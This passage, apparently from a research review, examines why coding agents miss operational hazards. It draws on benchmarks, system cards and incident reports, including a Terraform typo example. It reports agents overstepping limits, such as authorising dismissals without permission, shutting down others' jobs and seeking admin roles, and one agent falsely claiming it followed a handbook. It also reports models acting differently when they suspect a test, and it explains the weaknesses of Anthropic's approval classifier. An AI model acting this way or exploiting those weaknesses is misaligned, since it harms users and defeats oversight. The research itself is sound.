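In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files. The agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file and with a model-generated file. They also tried generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of real programming problems. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and generated files lowered it slightly, but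 both differences were small enough to be chance. Generated files raised the cost by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, while the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Much of the extra cost came from additional testing and searching.

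*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved 53% of attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% and 57%. The study had only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri also examined attempts that nearly succeeded and found that they failed because of poor design or coding errors, not because the agent lacked a fact that the file could have supplied.

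Both studies score an attempt by whether tests pass. A line in the file that kept an agent from deleting a database would add nothing to the score, so the results provide little evidence about hazards. In a side analysis, Khatri looked at one project whose file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. The difference comes from a handful of tasks and could be due to chance, but it suggests that a written warning can change an agent's behavior even when its success rate stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also describes a plausible role for narrow rules that prevent a particular failure, provided that teams test each one.

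### Whether agents follow long policies

If short files help a little, a company might try writing everything down, and HANDBOOK.md tests something close to that. Panavas and colleagues at the data company Surge AI built 65 tasks in finance, insurance, logistics, medical billing and human resources, each with its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The request was usually mundane, such as dealing with the day's email, and the handbook determined what the agent should do and when it should stop. Programs checked whether the agent had done everything required and nothing forbidden.

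On the July 2026 leaderboard, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts, and most other leading models did so in fewer than 25%. A task has about 13 criteria, and missing one fails the attempt. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one about 92% of the time would score about 36%. When the researchers allowed one miss, the leading models' scores roughly doubled. But the missed criterion was often an approval or a hold, and those are the parts of a policy that prevent damage.

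Under one handbook, only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for authorisation from the two people, noted that there was none, and carried out the dismissal anyway. In another task, a laboratory result was one day too old for an insurance request. The date was in the file's name, but Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file, then reported that it had strictly followed the handbook.

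These were office tasks, and the agents could not ask questions, so the percentages don't carry over directly to programming, but the contrast with instruction files is still informative. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested averaged 641 words, and many of their instructions named a tool to use, which helps an agent get on with its task. Half of the handbooks were longer than about 15,000 tokens, and the rules that agents broke often required them to stop. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits outside the model, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion.

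### Hazards that no file lists

Somebody can only put a hazard in an instruction file if they know the fact, realise it could matter and foresee roughly which action would trigger it. Neither Crane nor GitLab's engineers could have warned an agent about their backups, because they didn't know anything was wrong with them. After an incident, the hazard is easy to describe and often gets written down. Instruction files therefore work best for hazards that somebody has already encountered, as launch checklists do for people.

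*PRAXIS* calls it impractical to ask developers to write down every unwritten constraint, and the ones they do write down go out of date. For example, the note "Staging has its own disk" becomes false if someone later merges that disk with another to save money. An outdated note can be worse than none, because an agent that relies on it may not check the current setup.

A file can instead give the agent a way to find such facts. "Before deleting storage, list everything that uses it" covers shared disks that nobody has noticed, and it stays correct when the disks change. The load balancer needs a different instruction. "Consider what could go wrong" covers both, but the agent still has to think of the hazard itself.

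## Hazards the agent could find but does not look for

An agent can also miss a hazard because it does not check a fact that would reveal it, even when one command would find that fact. The fact may be in a price list, a page of documentation or the output of a read-only program. Even a spelling correction can go wrong in this way.

### A misspelt name in a configuration file

The following example is an illustration, built on the documentation of Terraform, a deployment tool made by HashiCorp. Engineers describe the servers, databases and networks they want in text files, and Terraform creates or changes the real ones to match. Suppose that someone mistyped the name of a company's load balancer years ago as "web-prodution", and that an engineer now asks a coding agent to fix the spelling. The agent adds the missing letter to one line of a file. When Terraform next runs, it goes through these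 steps:

1. It reads the configuration, which now has the correct spelling.
2. It compares the configuration with the state, its record of the objects it manages. The state still has the old name.
3. It checks whether the existing load balancer can take a new name. That depends on the cloud company's API, and the plugin that connects Terraform to that cloud holds the answer for each setting.
4. If the API allows the change, Terraform plans an update. If it doesn't, Terraform plans to destroy the load balancer and create another one with the new name.
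5. It prints the plan. Nothing happens to the live system until a person or a program applies it.

HashiCorp's *ForceNew* describes how a plugin's developers mark a setting that can't change on an existing object. Any change to the value of a marked setting triggers a replacement, and one added letter is a change like any other. By default, Terraform destroys the old object before it creates the new one, according to the documentation quoted in the forum thread *Terraform destroys resources before updating dependent resources*. In the meantime, visitors can't reach the site. If the load balancer's name is a marked setting, the plan will contain something like this:

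```
# example_load_balancer.web must be replaced
-/+ resource "example_load_balancer" "web" {
  ~ name = "web-prodution" -> "web-production"  # forces replacement
}
```

The words "must be replaced" and the symbol "-/+" also appear in the sample output in HashiCorp's *Recreate resources overview*. They mean that Terraform will destroy the object and create a new one. A reply to dashraf in *Terraform forces undesirable replacement on resources* explains that the comment "forces replacement" shows which setting is responsible.

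An engineer who read those lines would probably leave the typo alone or wait to fix it until traffic is low. Terraform's `create_before_destroy` option shortens or avoids the outage by creating the new load balancer before destroying the old one. But the new load balancer may have a different address, in which case anything that points to the old one must be updated.

A reviewer who looks only at the file sees one extra letter, and the application's tests pass because the application hasn't changed. Producing a plan is harmless and would reveal the danger. But many companies have an automated system that applies configuration changes after someone approves them, so the agent can finish its task without producing a plan. The agent would produce one only if it suspected that changing the name could do more than rename something.

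An agent can produce a Terraform plan and still miss a hazard in it. The plan dashraf posted was a 69.7 KB file, long enough for a reader to overlook a single line. It listed replacements although dashraf believed nothing had changed, so even someone who knows what they edited can't predict everything Terraform will do.

### Cases that users reported

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies failures that users of coding tools reported publicly, and two of those failures resemble the Terraform example.

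In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a database and related services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. It also created web hosting and storage accounts that duplicated ones the developer already had, and it gave no warning about the cost. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill for $2,400 arrived. The database accounted for $2,250 of that, and a suitable setup would have cost roughly $30.

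According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the agent had not checked the size of the data, the prices or the existing services, each of which it could have found with one query or one web page. The database it chose is a normal choice for a busy production system, and was a mistake here only because the dataset was tiny and only developers used it.

The other case involved Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's servers. In September 2025 a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live system. The agent imported a library for Amazon's S3 storage without checking that it would work on Workers. The system crashed with the error "DOMParser is not defined" because the library needed DOMParser, a component that web browsers supply but Workers does not. The developer had to do an emergency rollback.

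The developer had also told the agent to add code without modifying existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file. The import broke no instruction, because adding code was the task. A trial run on a test copy would probably have shown the error if the run loaded the library.

Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the import to agents' wider habit of setting up connections to other software from what they learned in training, without checking the environment they are working in. This is plausible here, since the library is Amazon's standard one for S3 and works in most JavaScript programs. The model had probably seen thousands of examples in which importing it was correct.

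In a third reported case, the agent did consult a source, but it was out of date. The agent relied on an eight-day-old CLAUDE.md file, concluded that a site's login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. The current code was available, and a single look at it would have been enough to correct the mistake.

These are users' accounts, and few include a full session log. As with PocketOS, they can't show whether the model considered the hazard before it acted.

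### Missing knowledge, or knowledge that goes unused

If asked whether changing a name in Terraform can force a replacement, a current model would very likely explain that it can, since Terraform's documentation has been public for years. A model that fails to check for this hazard is therefore probably not failing for lack of knowledge. The task is much harder than the question because a request to fix a typo doesn't hint at the hazard, whereas the question names it.

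Researchers can give a model the same tasks with and without a reminder to think about risks. This helps show whether the model lacks knowledge of a hazard or has the knowledge but does not use it. If the reminder contains no technical information and the model does better with it, the model already had the knowledge and was not using it. If the model misses the hazard even with the reminder, it may lack the knowledge, or the reminder may have been too general to elicit it.

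More specific reminders help to show whether an agent lacks the skill to avoid a hazard or has the skill but doesn't look for the hazard. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) includes three prompts with security reminders. The first asks only for good security practice and the avoidance of common vulnerabilities. The second also has the agent select the types of weakness that might apply, and the third, called the oracle, adds the relevant type to the general reminder. An agent that fails with the general reminder but succeeds with the oracle had the skill but needed to be told which type of weakness to look for.

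Most experiments of this kind test the security of generated code, because a program can attack the code automatically and record whether the attack works. Many of the vulnerabilities tested are dangerous in any system, so the results are only indirect evidence about hazards that depend on the particular system, such as those involving shared disks and load balancers.

### What a reminder changes

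*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested four recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 450 tasks, then repeated the tasks with one added sentence asking for code that worked and was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. With that sentence, the share of tasks with working, secure code rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for all the models except DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share with working code barely changed, and most tasks still ended without a secure solution.

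The gain is good evidence that the three models had knowledge they weren't using. The added sentence doesn't explain how to prevent any attack, so the models must already have been able to prevent the attacks they avoided only when it was included.

The researchers suggest that the remaining failures show a lack of knowledge about secure coding. That may be true of some, but the reminder didn't name any type of vulnerability, and their breakdown of the results points partly to another explanation. With the reminder, the three models succeeded on about 50% of tasks involving memory safety, file paths and deserialization (turning stored data back into objects). They stayed near the bottom on information exposure, where a program reveals data it should have withheld, and server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses that outsiders can't reach.

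Programmers can prevent most memory and file-path errors with techniques that are much the same everywhere. But to decide which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse, they need to know who is entitled to the data and what else is on the network. The researchers remark that a reminder to be secure doesn't make the agent think about these decisions. So the reminder seems to have helped least with the vulnerabilities that most resemble context-dependent hazards, although this interpretation is based on a few categories in one benchmark.

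Older models gained less from being told to write secure code. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested five models on 50 prompts, with and without an instruction to apply security best practices, and reports that the average rate of vulnerable code fell only from 64.8% to 60.8% with the instruction. GPT-4o improved by eight points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet by two and Gemini 2.5 Flash not at all, while Llama 3.3 70B got slightly worse. Memory allocation errors hardly changed in any of the models.

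The evidence is mixed, according to the literature review in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). Some studies found fewer weaknesses after a security prompt, but one, which tested five models in four programming languages, found that the prompt changed which weaknesses appeared without significantly reducing their number. In BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, a general reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, but not others. That could help explain why three of the four recent models gained so much more than the older ones. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies use different tasks and measures.

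A more detailed prompt does not necessarily give better results. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a test in which a model received specific security requirements for BaxBench tasks. When the model wrote the code in a single call, 86% of the working programs withstood every attack, compared with 65% when it had no security reminder. But the number of programs that both worked and withstood the attacks was almost the same, 18 of 28 with the requirements and 17 of 28 without, which implies that fewer programs worked with the requirements (about 21, compared with about 26). When an agent wrote the code, slightly fewer programs passed both tests with the requirements than without. With samples this small, all of these differences could be chance.

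A reminder can also change a model's reasoning about a risk more than it changes the code. *Decalage* (2026) tested four small code models with a general prompt and a security prompt for the same software requirements. The security prompt more than doubled the share of the models' reasoning that dealt with threats, resource handling and input validation. The code only partly reflected this reasoning, which often mentioned checks that a keyword search didn't find in the program, though the search may have missed some. The increase in such reasoning wasn't detectably larger for requirements that involved security than for others, so the prompt seems to have raised caution across all requirements instead of where it mattered.

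An agent's working text may mention a check that the agent never makes. For example, an agent may write "I should make sure this disk isn't shared" and then delete the disk without looking. The result behind this warning comes from small models, which are a poor guide to what the strongest agents do.

For recent models, then, at least part of the security gap arises because nothing in the task prompts them to use knowledge they already have. It is still unclear how much this explains missed operational hazards, because none of these experiments gave an agent a deployment or deletion with a hidden danger and varied only the reminder. For the typo, such an experiment would compare asking the agent to fix the spelling, to fix it and consider what could go wrong, and to check whether Terraform will replace anything. If agents succeeded only with the last request, general advice in an instruction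 file would do little to protect load balancers.

### Whether agents read the right files

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether agents look before they act. It uses 7,427 short tasks built from 115 real Python projects. Depending on the task, the agent must write a missing function, move or delete files, or run or test a piece of code. Programs and an AI judge then check each attempt for 11 kinds of misbehaviour, such as editing code that nobody asked the agent to touch.

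The researchers ran 1,000 of these tasks on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each in three open-source harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno). They also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents fail.

Of the 11 measures, file reading comes closest to measuring missed checks. Each task lists the files the agent should inspect, such as every file that uses a function it is about to move. The judge reads the log and fails the attempt if the agent skipped a listed file or opened an unlisted one.

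| Type of task | Attempts with wrong file reading, nine open-source combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 22% to 33% | 23% |
| Moving and deleting files | 39% to 68% | 19% |
| Running and testing code | 51% to 99% | 74% |

The figures for writing code are averages across three types of task. Two types need nothing outside the file the agent is editing, and the nine open-source combinations had no failures on them. On the third type, which requires other files, they failed in 65% to 100% of attempts.

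Some of these failures are clearly missed checks. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to move a function to another file and keep everything that used it working. It opened only two of the five relevant files before making the change. In a manual inspection, Do and colleagues found agents acting before they had understood the project.

But the measure also counts reading too much as a failure. A careful agent that opens one extra file, perhaps to rule out a danger, gets the same mark as one that opens nothing, and the published rates don't separate the two. An agent can get this mark and still complete the task. On running and testing code, the judge marked Claude Code as reading the wrong files in 73.5% of attempts, but Claude Code failed to do what the user asked in only 0.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash in Agno had the highest average for any of the three types of task, 98.5% on running and testing code,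 but it also failed 97.5% of those tasks. It hardly worked at all in that harness, so its rate doesn't show what a competent agent overlooks.

In one set of deletion tasks, the researchers placed a file from a different project into a folder, where its links to other code no longer worked, and asked the agent to remove it. GPT-5 in smolagents read the right files in 98% of 50 attempts but still deleted at least one file it should have kept in 92%. Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands read the wrong files every time but made an unwanted deletion in only 26%. Do and colleagues attribute wrong deletions to agents not analyzing the links between files. GPT-5 had opened the right files, though, so it more probably misjudged what it read.

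The harness also made a large difference. On running and testing code, GPT-5 read the wrong files in 51% of attempts in smolagents, 62% in OpenHands and 98% in Agno. Whether an agent looks therefore depends partly on which tools it has and how easy they make it to look.

### Rules, tools or both

Do and colleagues conclude that these are failures of control over actions, which call for better tools, rather than "knowledge failures that better prompting could resolve". Their remedy, CODE-KIT, combines 12 written rules with five narrow tools. The rules include inspecting relevant files and dependencies before any change and limiting changes to what the task requires. One tool lists the files that use a function, and another lists the project files that a given file imports. The other three extract, rewrite or remove a single function, so that the agent doesn't have to overwrite a whole file.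 For each task, a separate model selects the rules and tools that seem relevant.

The researchers also tested the rules alone and the tools alone, so their claim can be checked. These tests used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of attempts with each problem, averaged over the three task types.

| Harness and remedy | Wrong file reading | Unwanted edits to existing code or its description | Task not done as asked |
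|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, no remedy | 52.2 | 11.9 | 32.1 |
| smolagents, rules only | 39.3 | 11.7 | 44.0 |
| smolagents, tools only | 43.7 | 4.7 | 52.6 |
| smolagents, CODE-KIT | 20.7 | 0.3 | 23.9 |
| OpenHands, no remedy | 59.9 | 16.9 | 40.1 |
| OpenHands, rules only | 56.1 | 18.6 | 46.9 |
| OpenHands, tools only | 56.7 | 9.6 | 38.8 |
| OpenHands, CODE-KIT | 43.5 | 10.7 | 24.8 |

The claim holds for unwanted edits. Written rules hardly affected them, while tools that can change only one function prevented many. This makes sense because an agent that has to rewrite a whole file to change one function can damage the rest of the file, even with careful instructions.

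For file reading, the results do not suggest that prompting is a weaker remedy than tools when the problem is that the agent doesn't look. In smolagents, the rules alone cut the rate of wrong reading by 13 percentage points, and the tools alone cut it by 8.5. On smolagents's code-writing tasks, the rules cut the rate from 32.5% to 16%. In OpenHands, rules and tools both had small effects of about the same size. The differences between rules and tools could be chance.

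Agents that received the rules did what the user asked less often in both harnesses. This counts against rules as a complete solution, but tools alone raised failures in smolagents by even more. These failure rates are less reliable than the rates for file reading, because the AI judge agreed with human annotators in 96.5% of cases on file reading but in only 72% on whether the agent had done the task.

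Rules and tools worked best together. CODE-KIT reduced wrong reading in smolagents by 31 points, more than the sum of the two separate reductions, and agents also completed more tasks. One explanation is that tools make it easier for the agent to do the checks that rules call for, so each helps more when the other is present. But CODE-KIT also adds a model, Gemini 3 Flash, to select the rules and tools for each task. This model is newer than the one doing the work, and some of the improvement may come from how well it selects. Testing selected rules and selected tools separately would have helped to settle this.

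With Qwen3-Coder, CODE-KIT cut wrong file reading by 21 points in smolagents and 18 in OpenHands, so the benefit isn't confined to one model. It did much less to prevent changes to the surrounding system, such as installing packages or altering the project's version history, which are closer to the hazards that cause outages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in smolagents, these changes rose slightly, from 6.5% of attempts to 7.4%. In OpenHands they fell from 26.2% to 16.4%, but the rules alone had brought them down to 17.6%. Do and colleagues acknowledge that their tools address imprecise editing and don't constrain what an agent does when it runs code.

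Similar tools could help with operational hazards if they look up the right facts. A harness could produce a Terraform plan after every configuration change and show the agent only the lines that mention a replacement. The agent would then see that the typo is dangerous without having suspected it. Someone would still have to build a tool for each kind of hazard, and an incomplete tool can mislead the agent. CODE-KIT's import tool lists only a file's direct imports, and Do and colleagues found that an agent may treat the list as complete and look no further.

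## Proceeding, asking or stopping when something looks wrong

Suppose the harness does show the agent the relevant lines of the Terraform plan. The user asked only for a corrected spelling, but the plan lists the load balancer as "must be replaced". The agent still has to work out how this would affect the site and decide what to do.

### Four choices and their costs

- Go on and apply the change. This costs the user nothing extra if a few minutes offline don't matter, and a great deal if customers are in the middle of paying.
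- Try a version that the user can reverse. The agent could set up a second load balancer, move visitors to it and keep the old one until everything works. This takes more work, and the user pays for two load balancers for a while.
- Ask whether to go ahead. This takes a minute if the user is at the keyboard, but if the user has left the agent running overnight, the task may wait until morning.
- Stop and report. The agent leaves the typo alone and explains why. The user doesn't get the correction, which in this case hardly matters.

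Asking the user is worthwhile when the expected loss from proceeding is greater than the loss from asking, provided the user would give the right answer. In symbols, this is p × L > c, where p is the chance that proceeding does harm, L is the loss if it does, and c is the loss from asking. If a deletion has a 1% chance of destroying 100 hours of work, the expected loss is one hour, so a two-minute question is worthwhile, but one that would hold up urgent work for eight hours is not.

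The agent can often improve these numbers before it decides. A read-only query may bring p close to 0 or 1, a reversible version of the action reduces L, and working on another part of the task while waiting reduces c. But the agent has to estimate p and L itself, and if its estimates are too low, it will proceed when it should have asked.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent can ask about a gap in a request only if it notices the gap. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tests models on underspecified versions of SWE-bench problems, which leave out facts or constraints needed to determine the right action. It separately evaluates whether a model notices that the request is incomplete, asks a useful question and uses the answer.

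In a study that first appeared in February 2025, models had trouble telling complete requests from incomplete ones. When they did interact with the user about an incomplete request, they obtained the important facts, and their performance rose by up to 74% over runs without interaction. The wording suggests a relative gain, so at best a model that solved 20% of the problems alone would solve about 35% with the user's help. These results suggest that the models had more trouble noticing missing information than asking for it. The study is too old to show much about how well current models notice such gaps.

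*ClarEval* (2026) makes coding problems ambiguous in three ways: by removing the goal, leaving out necessary constraints, or replacing precise terms with vague ones. A missing constraint is the most similar to a context-dependent hazard, because the request can still look complete. But the benchmark's standard instructions tell the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details. A user who types "fix the login page" hasn't given that instruction, so an agent that asks good questions in this test may ask none in ordinary use. Newer work cited in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) covers ambiguous data-science tasks and when to ask during a long task.

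Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples, adapted from the company's incident log, of agents that guessed what a user meant when a short question would have settled it. One user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in git). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

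In the clarification studies, the user can supply what the request left out, but a user asked about a hazard may not know the answer, as Crane didn't. Approval from someone who doesn't know about the danger doesn't make an action safe, so the agent has to include what it has found in its question. A user might quickly say yes to "May I delete this volume?" but probably wouldn't if the agent added that production also uses it.

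A model can also get better at guessing what people want. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 "can produce high-quality results from even ambiguous requests". Such a model can ask fewer questions about layout or naming, where a sensible guess is usually good enough. But guessing intentions better doesn't help it find out which disk is shared.

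### "Reckless" actions in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic described its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in an April 2026 system card. In it, Anthropic calls a model's behaviour reckless when the model appears to ignore stated or common-sense safety constraints. Anthropic uses the word loosely, without implying anything about the model's reasoning.

Several of the cases come from ordinary engineering work. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another case, it posted a user's code-related material on a public web page, which the user hadn't wanted. During training, Anthropic also saw the model make sweeping changes when asked for a local fix, and enter placeholder data into what looked like production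 systems. Anthropic considers the final version much improved, but the most common theme in its employees' feedback was still that the model kept going when it should have waited for a person.

In its article on auto mode, Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour. An agent makes an honest mistake when, for example, it mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. An overeager agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of, such as using a credential it found. The PocketOS deletion may have involved both. More information about the system can prevent an honest mistake, but it won't necessarily stop an agent that already knows it is exceeding its task.

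Anthropic built a test of this decision for the Mythos Preview card. The agent is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, is short of time and can't reach a person. A second model simulates the output of its commands. The agent fails if it does something destructive or gives up before looking properly for a safe way to finish. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 0.3% of attempts and gave up too early in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, puts the combined failure rate at 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, and 25.0% for Opus 4.5.

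That is a large improvement in a few months, but the test leaves out the option of asking, and a simulated system may contain fewer surprises than a real one. Anthropic's second test therefore started from real internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. The researchers cut each record off just before that action and had the model being tested choose the next step. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview chose a destructive step in 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40% to 48%.

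These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because every session had already gone wrong at that point. Anthropic also warns that the size of the gap between the models depends heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. And because the researchers sampled only one action, an agent that ran a harmless query first and deleted the files one step later would pass. Still, both models usually did something else when they got a second try, so whether an agent goes ahead at such a moment seems to depend partly on chance. Seeing an agent handle a risky step correctly once is therefore weak evidence that it will do so the next time.

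Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity during unwanted actions, including deception and overeager work. It regularly found patterns associated with breaking rules or security risks, even when the model's written reasoning didn't clearly mention them. In June 2026 Anthropic drew the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. If that is right, some failures happen at the last step of a check, after the model has noticed the danger, and telling it about the danger again may not help. But a pattern linked to risk doesn't prove that the model weighed the risk as a person would.

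*Reckless Agentic Behavior* gives a better idea of the cause. It describes experiments in which Anthropic strengthened particular patterns while the model worked. Strengthening patterns linked to calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns linked to frustration, or to a cautious, perfectionist character, had the opposite effects. Some destructive actions may therefore happen because the model acts before it has thought much about the risk.

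In other cases the model thinks about the warning sign but misjudges it. In a review of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 repeatedly writing that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that wrongly believes it is working in staging makes the same kind of error.

Anthropic has reported further progress since then, with some exceptions. Its card for Mythos 5.1 says the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints, but accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic told Goel that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released in November, matched or beat recent versions on most alignment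 measures (*Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*).

However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the 5.2 models more often voiced suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might be careful because it suspects a test, and less careful in a company's actual systems.

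OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes a similar resampling test. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the results as a step backwards from GPT-5.4, with the agent taking more aggressive actions, though he finds the graph hard to read. OpenAI has since released newer models.

### Measures that work without the agent's judgment

Engineers can also limit the damage from a wrong decision in advance. The usual measures protect against different things.

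| Measure | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly scoped token: a key that permits only certain operations in certain places | A key for web domains can't delete a database. | Mistakes within the permitted range, such as deleting a staging disk that production also uses |
| Dry run: a program lists what it would do without doing it | Surprises that the program can predict, such as replacing a load balancer | Effects on systems the program doesn't know about, and warnings that nobody reads |
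| Delayed deletion: the provider keeps deleted data for some days | Permanent loss, if someone notices in time | The outage until someone restores the data, and damage that involves no deletion, such as overwritten records |
| Separate backup: a copy that the agent's keys can't reach | Permanent loss of most data, whatever the cause | Loss of changes made after the last copy, and the outage during recovery |
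| Confirmation prompt: the action waits for a person's approval | Dangers that are visible in the prompt, if the person reads it | Dangers that the prompt doesn't show, and approval out of habit |

A scoped token works only if its limits are chosen well, and the agent may now be the one choosing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. An automated check caught the mismatch. Limiting where a token works also prevents different mistakes from limiting which operations it allows. A token restricted to staging would still let an agent delete a staging disk that holds the live database. A token that can't delete storage would prevent that.

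Whether a dry run happens depends on the agent's judgment unless something else requires it. A company can set its deployment system to produce a Terraform plan for every change and to block any plan that destroys or replaces an object until a person approves it. But if the change replaces a load balancer, the plan won't show that a partner company's firewall accepts traffic only from the old one's address.

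Delayed deletion and backups help even when nobody foresees the hazard, but they protect only data. They can't recall an email sent to 50,000 customers by mistake, and they wouldn't have prevented the $2,400 Azure bill. The developer needed a spending limit for that.

A confirmation prompt helps only if a person answers it. When a provider's API just requires the caller to repeat the database's name, an agent can supply it without human input. The extra step might make the agent reconsider, but that again relies on its judgment.

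### Approving by habit

Claude Code long asked for approval before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in August 2026 gave the figure as 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic suspects that many people approve permission prompts without reading them.

Users' settings are better evidence than the approval rate that permission prompts wear people down. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either turned them off at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The approval rate doesn't prove this on its own, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command does.

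In another experiment, which Anthropic paid for, a research company had 1,053 professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

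The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers looking after their own database might do better. But these commands were obviously dangerous, and people would probably catch even fewer context-dependent hazards, which look like ordinary commands. The drop over long sessions is consistent with habit, though people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

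Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews riskier actions before they run. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. With so few overeager actions tested, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

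Results from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do different work. Anthropic was also promoting the feature when it published these figures.

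The classifier is particularly weak at catching hazards that depend on context. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands. Anthropic also withholds the agent's reasoning, so that the agent can't use it to get something approved. If a query has just shown that staging and production share a disk, the classifier doesn't have that result. It has to judge a command mainly by how destructive it looks and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts about the system, such as whether a git repository is public and whether there is uncommitted work that a reset could discard.

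In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites history on the server. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. People may read requests for review more carefully if they see only a few a week, but the experiment didn't test that.

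## What training rewards

Whether an agent checks before it deletes something depends partly on what its training rewarded. A language model first learns to predict text, and later stages of training make it useful. An important stage for coding agents is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries tasks many times and a program checks which attempts succeeded. In a 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this the "de facto new major stage" of training.

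### How a coding agent learns from tests

The leading laboratories publish little about their training tasks. Surge AI, the company behind HANDBOOK.md, has described a coding run in detail, though it sells training data and so has an interest in showing that such data works. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 tasks. A typical task goes like this:

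1. A program starts a disposable container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. It holds a real software project at a fixed version.
2. The model receives an expert's request, such as to add a feature, and works on it by running commands.
3. It makes eight attempts from the same starting point. They differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
4. After each attempt, the program runs tests, including some that the model has never seen. Some cover the new feature, and others cover things that worked before and should still work.
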